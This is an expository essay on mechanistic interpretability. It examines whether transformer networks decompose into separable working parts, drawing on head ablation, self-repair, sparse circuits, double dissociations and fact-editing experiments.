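Many heads also seem dispensable. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed 70 to 90 percent of the heads in BERT with little loss in performance. Other researchers removed the 48 heads of a smaller model one at a time, and 17 of the removals did substantial harm. Some heads with easily interpreted patterns did not matter.

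How concentrated a function is depends on the model. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how models answer questions about pictures that conflict with what the models have learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads push towards the learned answer. Removing all of them often changed the answer, but in 85.5 percent of those cases, removing just one would not have. Removing a single head still weakened the learned answer measurably, though the final answers alone would not have shown this. In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3 percent of the combined effect of the corresponding heads.

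A result from biology looks more like real holism, though it has another possible explanation. Geneformer is a network trained on data about which genes are active in single cells, and some of its heads seem to track which genes regulate others. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that disrupting the five or ten heads that tracked this best had no effect on how well the model predicted the results of disabling a gene, and that silencing the MLPs in three successive layers had no effect either. The researchers conclude that the signal is spread across the whole network. But the model's score on this task may also depend very little on those layers, in which case it can't be used to tell how work is divided among them.

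### Attention functions that cross heads

A function spread over several attention heads may still be a single part of the network, even though it does not correspond to any one head. Bushnaq and colleagues found examples of this in a small language model when they split its weights into simple subcomponents with their method, VPD.

To decide where to look in a text, an attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from each earlier one, and attends most where the two match. VPD splits the weights that compute queries and keys, so it also splits the score:

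attention score = sum over all pairs of (activity of query part) × (match between the two parts at this distance) × (activity of key part)

The second layer of the model has six heads. VPD found 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents there, which makes 720 possible pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues examined a few of the strongest:

| Query part is active on | Key part is active on | The pair attends to | Heads involved |
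| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly every token | Nearly every token | The last few tokens | Most of the six |
| Nearly every token (the same part) | Punctuation, line breaks and some common words | Recent boundaries in the text | Nearly all, at different distances |
| Verbs such as "is" and "seems" | "It" | An earlier "it", as in "it is" | Mainly two |
| Verbs such as "is" and "seems" (the same part) | "There", "here" and "it" | Phrases such as "there is" | Mainly two |

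Researchers would usually call one of these heads a "previous-token head", because it places about 60 percent of its attention on the token just before. That label leaves out the head's work on boundaries and the other heads that look at recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part in the table's first row, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query part made no visible difference.

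Most of the heads read different information from the recent tokens, so they do not seem to be copies of one another either. They may differ because a single head can carry only a limited amount of information.

This is good evidence that heads are the wrong units for these functions and that better ones exist. The better parts are still not perfectly separate. Two functions share a query part, so removing it would disturb both. The parts that detect "it" and "there" overlap, and the "it" detector often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The pair that looks at recent tokens is active almost all the time, so VPD's assumption that most parts are inactive is of little use here. The evidence also comes from only a handful of cases in one layer of a small model.

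### Self-repair

Removing one part of a network can also change what the other parts do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, using prompts that ask for a fact. They measured each layer's importance by how much its output adds directly to the answer's logit, the score from which the model calculates a token's probability. They also measured it by how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

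The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers also lose the input they got from the missing layer. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In one example, the researchers disabled a layer of attention heads, and another attention layer two layers later contributed more. Some late MLPs that normally push down the leading answer did so less. In the middle of the network, these changes together made up about 70 percent of the loss. The repair came from a few places, since the other attention layers barely changed.

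Engineers sometimes switch off random parts of a network during training, which could teach it to cope with damage. Chinchilla was not trained this way, and nobody has established why such networks repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* and found self-repair in models of many types and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting the original output.

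Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, directly measured the interaction between attention heads on a well-studied task. Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three heads contribute heavily to producing the right name, whose logit normally exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57. Removing all three changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing the three together with the eight did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

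Testing heads one at a time cannot distinguish a useless head from a backup head that has no effect until other heads are removed. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each head, first with the three main heads present and then with them gone, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, which is worse than chance. These backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to general damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result in an image model, where compensation depends on what the missing block computed and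 not on the size of the disturbance.

This behaviour does not fit a linear model like Neuberg's scheme for fermentation, where each step passes its product to the next and removing a step stops everything after it. In a transformer, all the layers read from and add to one running total, called the residual stream. If one head adds less than usual, every later head and MLP receives a different total and may add something different in turn. The residual stream is thus a little like ATP and phosphate in yeast, a shared supply that links distinct operations, although yeast enzymes affect one another in both directions, while a transformer's layers can only affect later ones within a single pass. Even so, the transformer's parts have different jobs and depend on a shared product, which is what Bechtel and Richardson mean by an integrated system.

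The word "repair" suggests that dormant parts take on a new job. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts were doing the same job all along. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false, and found in each one or two neurons responsible for slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied the strength of the signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They then measured how much various later parts contributed to the right answer:

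contribution of a part = baseline + coupling × λ

Suppose a hypothetical part has a baseline of 1 and a coupling of −3. Normally it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the right answer. It contributes 1 when the signal is removed and 4 when the signal is reversed. The part follows the same rule in all three cases, offsetting the main neurons. Someone who compared only the normal and damaged networks would see its contribution change from negative to positive, and might wrongly conclude that a backup had switched on.

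Of the 81 later parts that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between, with a typical error of 9 percent of each part's range. In the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

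This matters for White's test of whether a system can be decomposed, which asks whether a part obeys the same laws in isolation as in the whole. A part that switches to a new function when its neighbour disappears would fail. A counterweight passes because its rule includes its neighbour's signal, and researchers can measure that rule and use it to predict the effect of a removal. The evidence has two weaknesses. Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the 68 parts are not a random sample. And in models with two main neurons, slightly weakening both changed the later parts by more than the sum of the effects of weakening each alone, so one number for each pair of parts does not quite describe how they interact.

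The newest measurements compare models of different sizes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did similar amounts of damage to the name-finding heads of six Pythia models, which share the same training data. They then repeated the experiment while holding the heads that normally compensate at their usual outputs. Here are four of the six, with all figures in logits:

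| Weights | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the margin | Fall when compensating heads cannot adjust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The two smallest models did slightly better after the damage than before it, while the largest recovered only about a third of the loss. Much of the difference comes from heads that normally suppress the right name. These heads reduce the margin by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest model's margin can recover more when the damage weakens the signal they respond to.

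The last column makes it doubtful that the parts of large models are more independent. In the two larger models, stopping the compensating heads from adjusting made the fall bigger than the contribution removed, which means that changes elsewhere were adding to the damage. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel, though they have not tested this. A single head supplied 90 percent of the helpful response in the 1-billion-weight model, while in the largest model it took 34 heads to supply that share. Parts can therefore interact a great deal even when the net repair is small. These results come from one artificial task, and other abilities may behave differently.

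### Networks trained to come apart

Ordinary training does not reward separate parts, so some researchers have changed it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

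The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything outside it fixed at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

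The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects both single and double quotation marks. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark comes next.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. This suggests that the circuit could fail on long text, since two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers made a nested list very long, and the complete model did fail to add the second bracket. Because they had used their account of the parts to predict a mistake on new inputs, this result is stronger evidence for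 the account than a match with behaviour they already knew about.

Even these circuits are not isolated. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. The core of the bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network. Neither would look like a subsystem in Simon's sense if we only counted connections, but they can be studied separately because most of the outside connections don't affect the task. Some neurons also have more than one function, especially in the harder tasks.

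A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method ever to produce a leading model.

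These networks show that compact circuits can do these tasks, so the tasks do not require everything to be mixed together, but they do not show that ordinary networks use the same circuits. Ordinary models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar method, although any method that averages over the text would have the same weakness.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the sparse and ordinary models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other type. A similar experiment with colons worked less well. Because training pushed the two models to match, the sparse model may reproduce the ordinary model's activations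 through a different computation, just as a transcoder may do with a layer's outputs.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests whether single weights have jobs that people can describe. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models had such jobs, but this was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model included for comparison. That confirms the difference between the two kinds of network, but only for built-in units. The 16-fold gap in circuit size has the same limitation, because the researchers measured circuits in both models by counting the connections between neurons and channels. An ordinary network might have equally compact circuits made of other parts, such as VPD's subcomponents, and neither experiment would detect them.

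### What the accounts of large models leave out

The most ambitious attempt at a full account of models closer to those people use is Anthropic's. *Circuit Tracing* replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, and of the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, with cross-layer transcoders containing up to 30 million features. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the test included only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 percent confident.

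To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features miss, as "error nodes", so that the output matches exactly. Because this guarantees the match, the match is not evidence that the account is right. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* calls this a key limitation. An error node has no inputs in the diagram, so the diagram doesn't explain where the error comes from. The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original model, so the diagram can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved.

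A full diagram for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning removes about nine tenths of its nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by a further 20 percent. The pruned diagram may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

According to Gao and colleagues, a sequel by Kamath and colleagues (2025) made progress on attention by tracing which features cause a head to attend to particular positions. It seldom produced simple circuits, because the computation was spread across many heads. VPD avoids this difficulty by splitting the weights of all the heads together, though only in a model far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

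How much the unexplained part of a network matters depends on what that part does. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one side estimated roughly that an account covering 98 percent of GPT-4's advantage over simple word statistics would perform only as well as GPT-3.5. Such an account could cover grammar and common phrases but miss everything that made GPT-4 more capable, including anything dangerous. The other side replied that GPT-4's advantage probably comes from a few places where GPT-3.5 fails, not from being slightly better everywhere. If so, researchers should test their accounts in those places. One participant proposed doing this by adding the explanation of a large model's skill to a small model and measuring how much of the gap between the two it closes.

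### Holists and their opponents

Models often behave much the same without whole layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott took as evidence for holism. Self-repair explains this more specifically. If a network's elements were interchangeable, removing any three heads should trigger the same backups as long as the removal does similar damage, but in Gong and colleagues' experiment it did not. The holists are right, however, that removing a part does not reveal a fixed contribution. The three main heads in GPT-2 small appear to supply about a tenth of the margin when only they are removed, and far more when their backups are removed too.

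Their opponents can reply that most of this interaction is between attention heads, which are poor candidates for working parts. Two heads that share a function will seem entangled, just as two halves of a heart valve would, and finer parts might interact less. But Ahmad and colleagues studied single neurons and directions and still found that most of the parts they examined depended on the main neurons, which is a reason not to expect too much independence from finer parts. Those dependencies were regular enough to predict, though, which is more than a holist would expect.

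The unexplained remainder is harder to count as evidence for either side. Larger transcoders match the original model more often, which encourages those who think the missing parts can still be found. But larger transcoders also split features and create combined ones, so a better match does not necessarily mean more real parts. Strong evidence against the holists would be a remainder that shrank while the number of parts needed for each input stayed small and their interactions predictable. No experiment has yet measured all three together in a large model.

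## Whether a located part does the job assigned to it

Researchers usually infer what a part does by removing it and seeing which abilities the system loses. This method shows that the system needs the part for those abilities, but not that the part performs them. For example, a lamp goes dark when someone pulls out the plug, but the plug doesn't produce the light.

Bushnaq and colleagues divided the weights of a small language model into simple pieces called subcomponents. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent from the last attention layer essentially destroyed this prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think that this subcomponent mostly sets the typical size of the activations that later parts receive. When they kept it and removed the layer's other output subcomponents in the bracket circuit, the probability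 fell only to 0.498. Anyone who assigned bracket-matching to the part whose removal did the most damage would therefore have located it in the wrong place.

The errors a model makes after a part is removed can show more than how much damage the removal did. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the circuit's output subcomponents from the preceding attention layer, the model still predicted a closing bracket, but usually the wrong one. The probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and "]" from 0.015 to 0.075. This suggests that the removed parts carried information about which bracket the text had opened.

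Removal can also miss a part that does perform the operation, because other parts may compensate for its loss.

### Double dissociations

A person with an injured knee may be able to walk normally but not run. This is because running puts more strain on the knee, not because the knee is a special organ for running. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, use this example to explain why psychologists look for double dissociations, in which two patients have opposite deficits. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes one such pair. The patient PW could read 67 percent of concrete words but only 13 percent of abstract ones, while CAV could read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones. Neither kind of word was harder for both patients, so it is natural to infer that the brain handles the two kinds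 separately.

Damage to a single resource can produce an apparent double dissociation. Suppose that mild damage to a brain area lowers ability A to 60 percent and ability B to 90 percent, while severe damage to the same area lowers A to 20 percent and B to 5 percent. A patient with mild damage is then better at B than at A, and a patient with severe damage is better at A than at B. We can recognize such a case because the mildly injured patient does better on both tasks. PW and CAV do not fit this pattern, because each read more words of one kind than the other patient did.

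Even a pair like PW and CAV does not prove that there are separate pathways. David Plaut showed this in 1995 with a single network that learned to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings, and the meanings to their sounds. It represented meaning with 98 features, and a loop of "clean-up" units turned a roughly right meaning into the exact one. Concrete words had more features than abstract words, so processing them relied more on the loop, while processing abstract words relied more on the connections from the spelling. Cutting the connections from the spelling harmed abstract words more, and cutting those to the clean-up units harmed concrete words more.

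Every word used both sets of connections. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that standard reasoning would nevertheless infer from the dissociation that the network has separate modules for abstract and concrete words. Bechtel correctly replies that the network produces the dissociation because its parts do different things. Bullinaria agrees, and thinks the remaining dispute is about the word "module". But the two deficits are misleading about what the parts do. One part helps to correct meanings, and reading concrete words happens to need more correction.

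Malharin and colleagues found that even damage to a single set of connections can produce either deficit. They trained a simpler network on 80 words and made 100 damaged versions of it to serve as simulated patients. When they removed random connections between spelling and meaning, most of the patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a similar result in another network as the two tails of a bell curve. Random damage has varied effects, so anyone who searches for the most striking patients will find both extremes.

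Bullinaria objects that such double dissociations often come from networks that are too small. If each unit contributes heavily to performance, losing a few can change performance in any direction. In larger networks, the apparent double dissociations became single ones, but this could take tens or hundreds of times as many units as the task required. Language models have far more units, but a few attention heads or neurons can still account for much of the performance on a task, so size alone does not remove the problem.

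Chater concludes that a double dissociation alone cannot reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that each case has to be judged alongside other evidence. In a neural network, the most useful additional evidence would be the inputs and outputs of the two damaged parts.

### A chip whose parts are known

It is hard to know how often these inferences go wrong in brains, because nobody knows the right answers. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 processor. It was used in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, in an early Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, and can be simulated accurately enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

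Jonas and Kording treated the three games as three behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start:

| Effect of the removal | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| No game started | 1,560 |
| One or two games failed | 385 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a neuroscientist might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading". The transistors form circuits that do simple things, such as adding two binary digits, and any program can use these circuits. A transistor that was necessary only for Donkey Kong among the three games may well be necessary for a fourth. The 1,565 transistors whose removal seemed harmless may also have jobs, since the test recorded only whether a game started.

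An algorithm given all of the chip's connections used them to sort the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. These types partly matched real roles, such as storing a value or inverting a signal, but they did not explain how the chip runs a program.

The chip is nearly ideal for decomposition because it has registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder that interprets instructions. The lesions failed to reveal these parts because the experiment divided the chip and its activity wrongly. Single transistors are too small to be its main working parts, and "playing Donkey Kong" is not one of its operations. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

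They also describe a stricter standard for understanding a part. A researcher should be able to specify its inputs, its outputs and what it does in between accurately enough that an artificial replacement would work. The hand-built curve detectors for InceptionV1 approached this standard. The Donkey Kong transistor falls far short of it, because an engineer could not design a replacement from knowing only which game fails.

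### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are known before applying them to brains. Both 2025 versions of parameter decomposition were tested this way on toy networks. The attribution-based version estimates how much each component contributes to the output, and the stochastic version removes components at random.

One toy network squeezes five inputs into two numbers and then restores them. If the five inputs form a pentagon, the weights that compress them are:

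| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First number | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second number | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Setting the second number to zero makes input 2 look the same as input 5, and input 3 the same as input 4. A lesion study of the two numbers would therefore show that each is involved in almost everything. Removing the column for input 2 erases that input and leaves the others unchanged, so the columns are much better parts. According to Vigouroux and Sharkey, parameter decomposition finds exactly these columns, with one component for each input, and also finds one component for each input in the weights that restore the inputs.

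The designers had inserted a matrix between the two sets of weights, and it passes both numbers on unchanged. The method split this matrix into two pieces that are always active. Only their sum has a definite meaning, as in the earlier example of such a matrix.

The attribution-based method's developers built a larger toy model, in which 100 inputs share a smaller set of neurons. Parameter decomposition again finds one mechanism for each input. Vigouroux and Sharkey used their targeted version to look for the mechanisms behind only three of the inputs. It found those three, and they stayed inactive on the other inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues report that other researchers have used parameter decomposition to find induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy version of the task these heads perform.

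These results show that the method can find mechanisms that don't line up with neurons, which removing neurons one at a time would not do. But most of the toy models suit the method's assumptions that a network needs only a few of its mechanisms at once and that no mechanism duplicates another. Vigouroux and Sharkey deliberately built one toy model with a backup, which breaks the second assumption, and their method missed many of the duplicate parts. Success on a toy model is therefore good evidence only for larger networks that resemble it in the relevant way, and nobody knows how much duplication a large language model contains.

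### Locating and editing facts

Researchers can't check a located part of a trained language model against a known answer, so they often check it by editing. If they have found where a model stores a fact, they should be able to change the fact by editing that part.

The best-known attempt is by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They located facts with a method called causal tracing, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate with a sentence about the Space Needle. Asked which city it is in, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. If random noise is added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", the probability drops to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy version again, but restore the original activations at one word and a few neighbouring layers. The strength of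 the effect is:

(probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise)

If restoring some layers brings the probability back to 0.46, the effect is about 0.5, so the activations in those layers carry enough information to recover about half of the probability lost to the noise.

Averaged over many facts, the effect was large in the MLPs of early and middle layers, at the last word of the subject. Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of one such MLP so that the model would give a different answer about the subject. The model also gave the new answers when the prompts were reworded, and the edits did much less damage to answers about similar subjects than ordinary training did. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ordinary training always produced the new answer but also spoiled nearly 90 percent of the answers about similar subjects.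 Meng and colleagues took their results as evidence that they understood both where and how a model stores facts.

Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing and editing agree on individual facts as well as on average. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, and many appeared to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

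One reason for the mismatch is that the editing method worked almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The mismatch is therefore not just due to the editing method's high success rate.

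Tracing can correctly locate a fact even if editing a different layer changes the model's answer. Suppose that layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle", and that no layer adds anything for "Rome". Restoring those three layers in a noisy run brings back "Seattle", so tracing correctly identifies them. If someone then edits layer 15 to add 10 points for "Rome" whenever the text mentions the Space Needle, "Rome" outscores "Seattle" by 10 to 6, even though layer 15 did not help store the original fact.

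Hase and colleagues hypothesize that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage. Still, the example shows why a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. Such an edit proves that changing the model in one place can change its answer, but changes in many other places may do the same.

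Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this directly. Earlier researchers had tried to locate truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. For each head, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the head's activations whether an answer is true. They then adjusted the activations of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and the model's answers became more truthful.

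A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

Wang and Veitch first compared the 16 heads with random sets of 16, using the same simple adjustment. The located heads did much better, which suggested that they were special. They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set. The best edit to the located heads worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but in many cases the best edit to random heads did too. They also tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough. None of the five had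 a very accurate probe.

This is probably because a trained edit can add its own mechanism and only needs a place from which it can influence the output. The located heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still have some connection with truthfulness. But the experiment shows that an edit at a located part has to be compared with an equally good edit elsewhere. The first comparison with random heads did not meet this requirement, because the simple adjustment was better suited to the heads the probes had selected.

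*Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares places to edit more directly. It repeats causal tracing on Gemma-2-2B and uses the results to choose layers 3 to 10, but also tries editing the same 1,000 facts at eight different groups of layers. Vigouroux and Sharkey mention recent methods that make edits more precise, either by avoiding directions that other knowledge depends on or by changing only individual neurons. These methods are valuable for correcting a model, but a more precise edit is not necessarily closer to where the fact was stored.

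### Edits made from a network's own parts

An edit is a harder test when it is made by hand from parts already found, because no training can make up for a mistake about what the parts do. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)". They found six subcomponents in the third MLP of their model that are active on the first character of an emoticon but barely active on the same character elsewhere, so a colon before a list, for example, should barely activate them.

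Bushnaq and colleagues took one of the six and kept the direction it reads from the activations. They replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the score of the letter "o", to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o". The edit changed the output as they intended, and they could make the change stronger or weaker by scaling the new direction.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit's side effects with those of adapters, which are small trained additions to the same matrix. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of the emoticon less than the hand edit did, but it did worse on text in general. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have parts devoted to them, and they describe the example as cherry-picked and the test as preliminary.

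The experiment suggests that the subcomponent detects the start of an emoticon, because if it were active in many other places, the letter "o" would have turned up there as well. But the experiment doesn't show that the subcomponent affects which emoticon the model predicts. The edit discarded whatever the subcomponent originally wrote, so the edit would have worked just as well on a part that detects emoticons but has no effect on that prediction.

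Python programmers usually begin with the lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", which load two libraries and give them short names. Vigouroux and Sharkey studied a twelve-layer language model that had memorized both lines. They found 248 subcomponents that the model uses to complete the lines, and removed them one at a time. Some removals affected only "np", some only "pd", and some both. A few of the subcomponents that affected both were also important for other text, including some that are active at the beginning of every line.

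They erased the two completions by removing the parts specific to them. The model could no longer produce either one, while its predictions on other text barely changed, diverging from the original's by less than 0.01. For comparison, they ran an ordinary decomposition on the two lines alone. Its parts reproduced both completions, but removing any of them badly disrupted predictions on unrelated text. Reproducing a behaviour was therefore not enough to show that they had found the right parts.

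Next they rewired the model. They chose two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in an attention layer and one in an MLP, with one member of each pair specific to "np" and the other to "pd". They left what each part reads alone and exchanged what the two parts write, after adjusting for how strongly each is normally active:

| Part | Reads | Wrote before | Writes after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First of the pair | signs of "import numpy as" | towards "np" | towards "pd" |
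| Second of the pair | signs of "import pandas as" | towards "pd" | towards "np" |

The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in the middle of real code. The divergence was below 0.1 on most other tokens, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for an unrelated reason. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick a success from many failures.

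This swap is the best evidence so far that parts found by parameter decomposition do the jobs assigned to them. Nobody had trained the decomposition to allow it, and the researchers had predicted the result. If the parts had merely made the model more confident, or kept its activations at the right size, exchanging their outputs would have damaged the completions instead of swapping them. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that two short memorized phrases are an easy target, and that knowledge about the world will probably be harder to edit. The model is also tiny by current standards.

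### Performing an operation and merely affecting it

Philosophers often define causes in terms of interventions. As Millière and Buckner explain it, X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. A part that only keeps the network running passes this test. To perform an operation, a part also has to turn particular inputs into particular outputs, and something later in the network has to use the result. Here is how three kinds of part should do on the tests described above:

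| Test | Part that keeps the network running | Detector whose output nothing uses | Part that performs the operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing it destroys the ability | Yes | No | Yes, unless there is a backup |
| A probe finds the relevant information in it | Not necessarily | Yes | Usually |
| A trained edit there can change the answer | Often | Often | Often |
| Giving it a new output changes the answer | Yes, but on all kinds of input | Yes | Yes |
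| Exchanging outputs with a similar part exchanges the answers | No | No | Yes |

The exchange is the only test that can distinguish the last column from the other two on its own. Removal and probing can do so together, because a part that keeps the network running doesn't necessarily carry the relevant information, and removing a detector the network doesn't use does no harm. But a part could pass both tests and still do something other than its label suggests, like the clean-up units in Plaut's network.

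An exchange works best for operations that resemble a lookup, where each input has its own answer. For a calculation, researchers need to state a rule and check it on new inputs, preferably ones where the rule predicts that the model will make a mistake. Gao and colleagues did this when they worked out that a circuit averages its signal for open brackets and correctly predicted that the model would fail on long lists.

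A part that passes these tests may not be the only one that performs the operation. To look for duplicates, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed each subcomponent from the full model and from a circuit made only of the parts they had found. If a removal hurts performance in the circuit but not in the full model, something outside the circuit must be able to perform the same operation. They found no sign of this for the two Python lines, though the check was informative for only a small fraction of the subcomponents.
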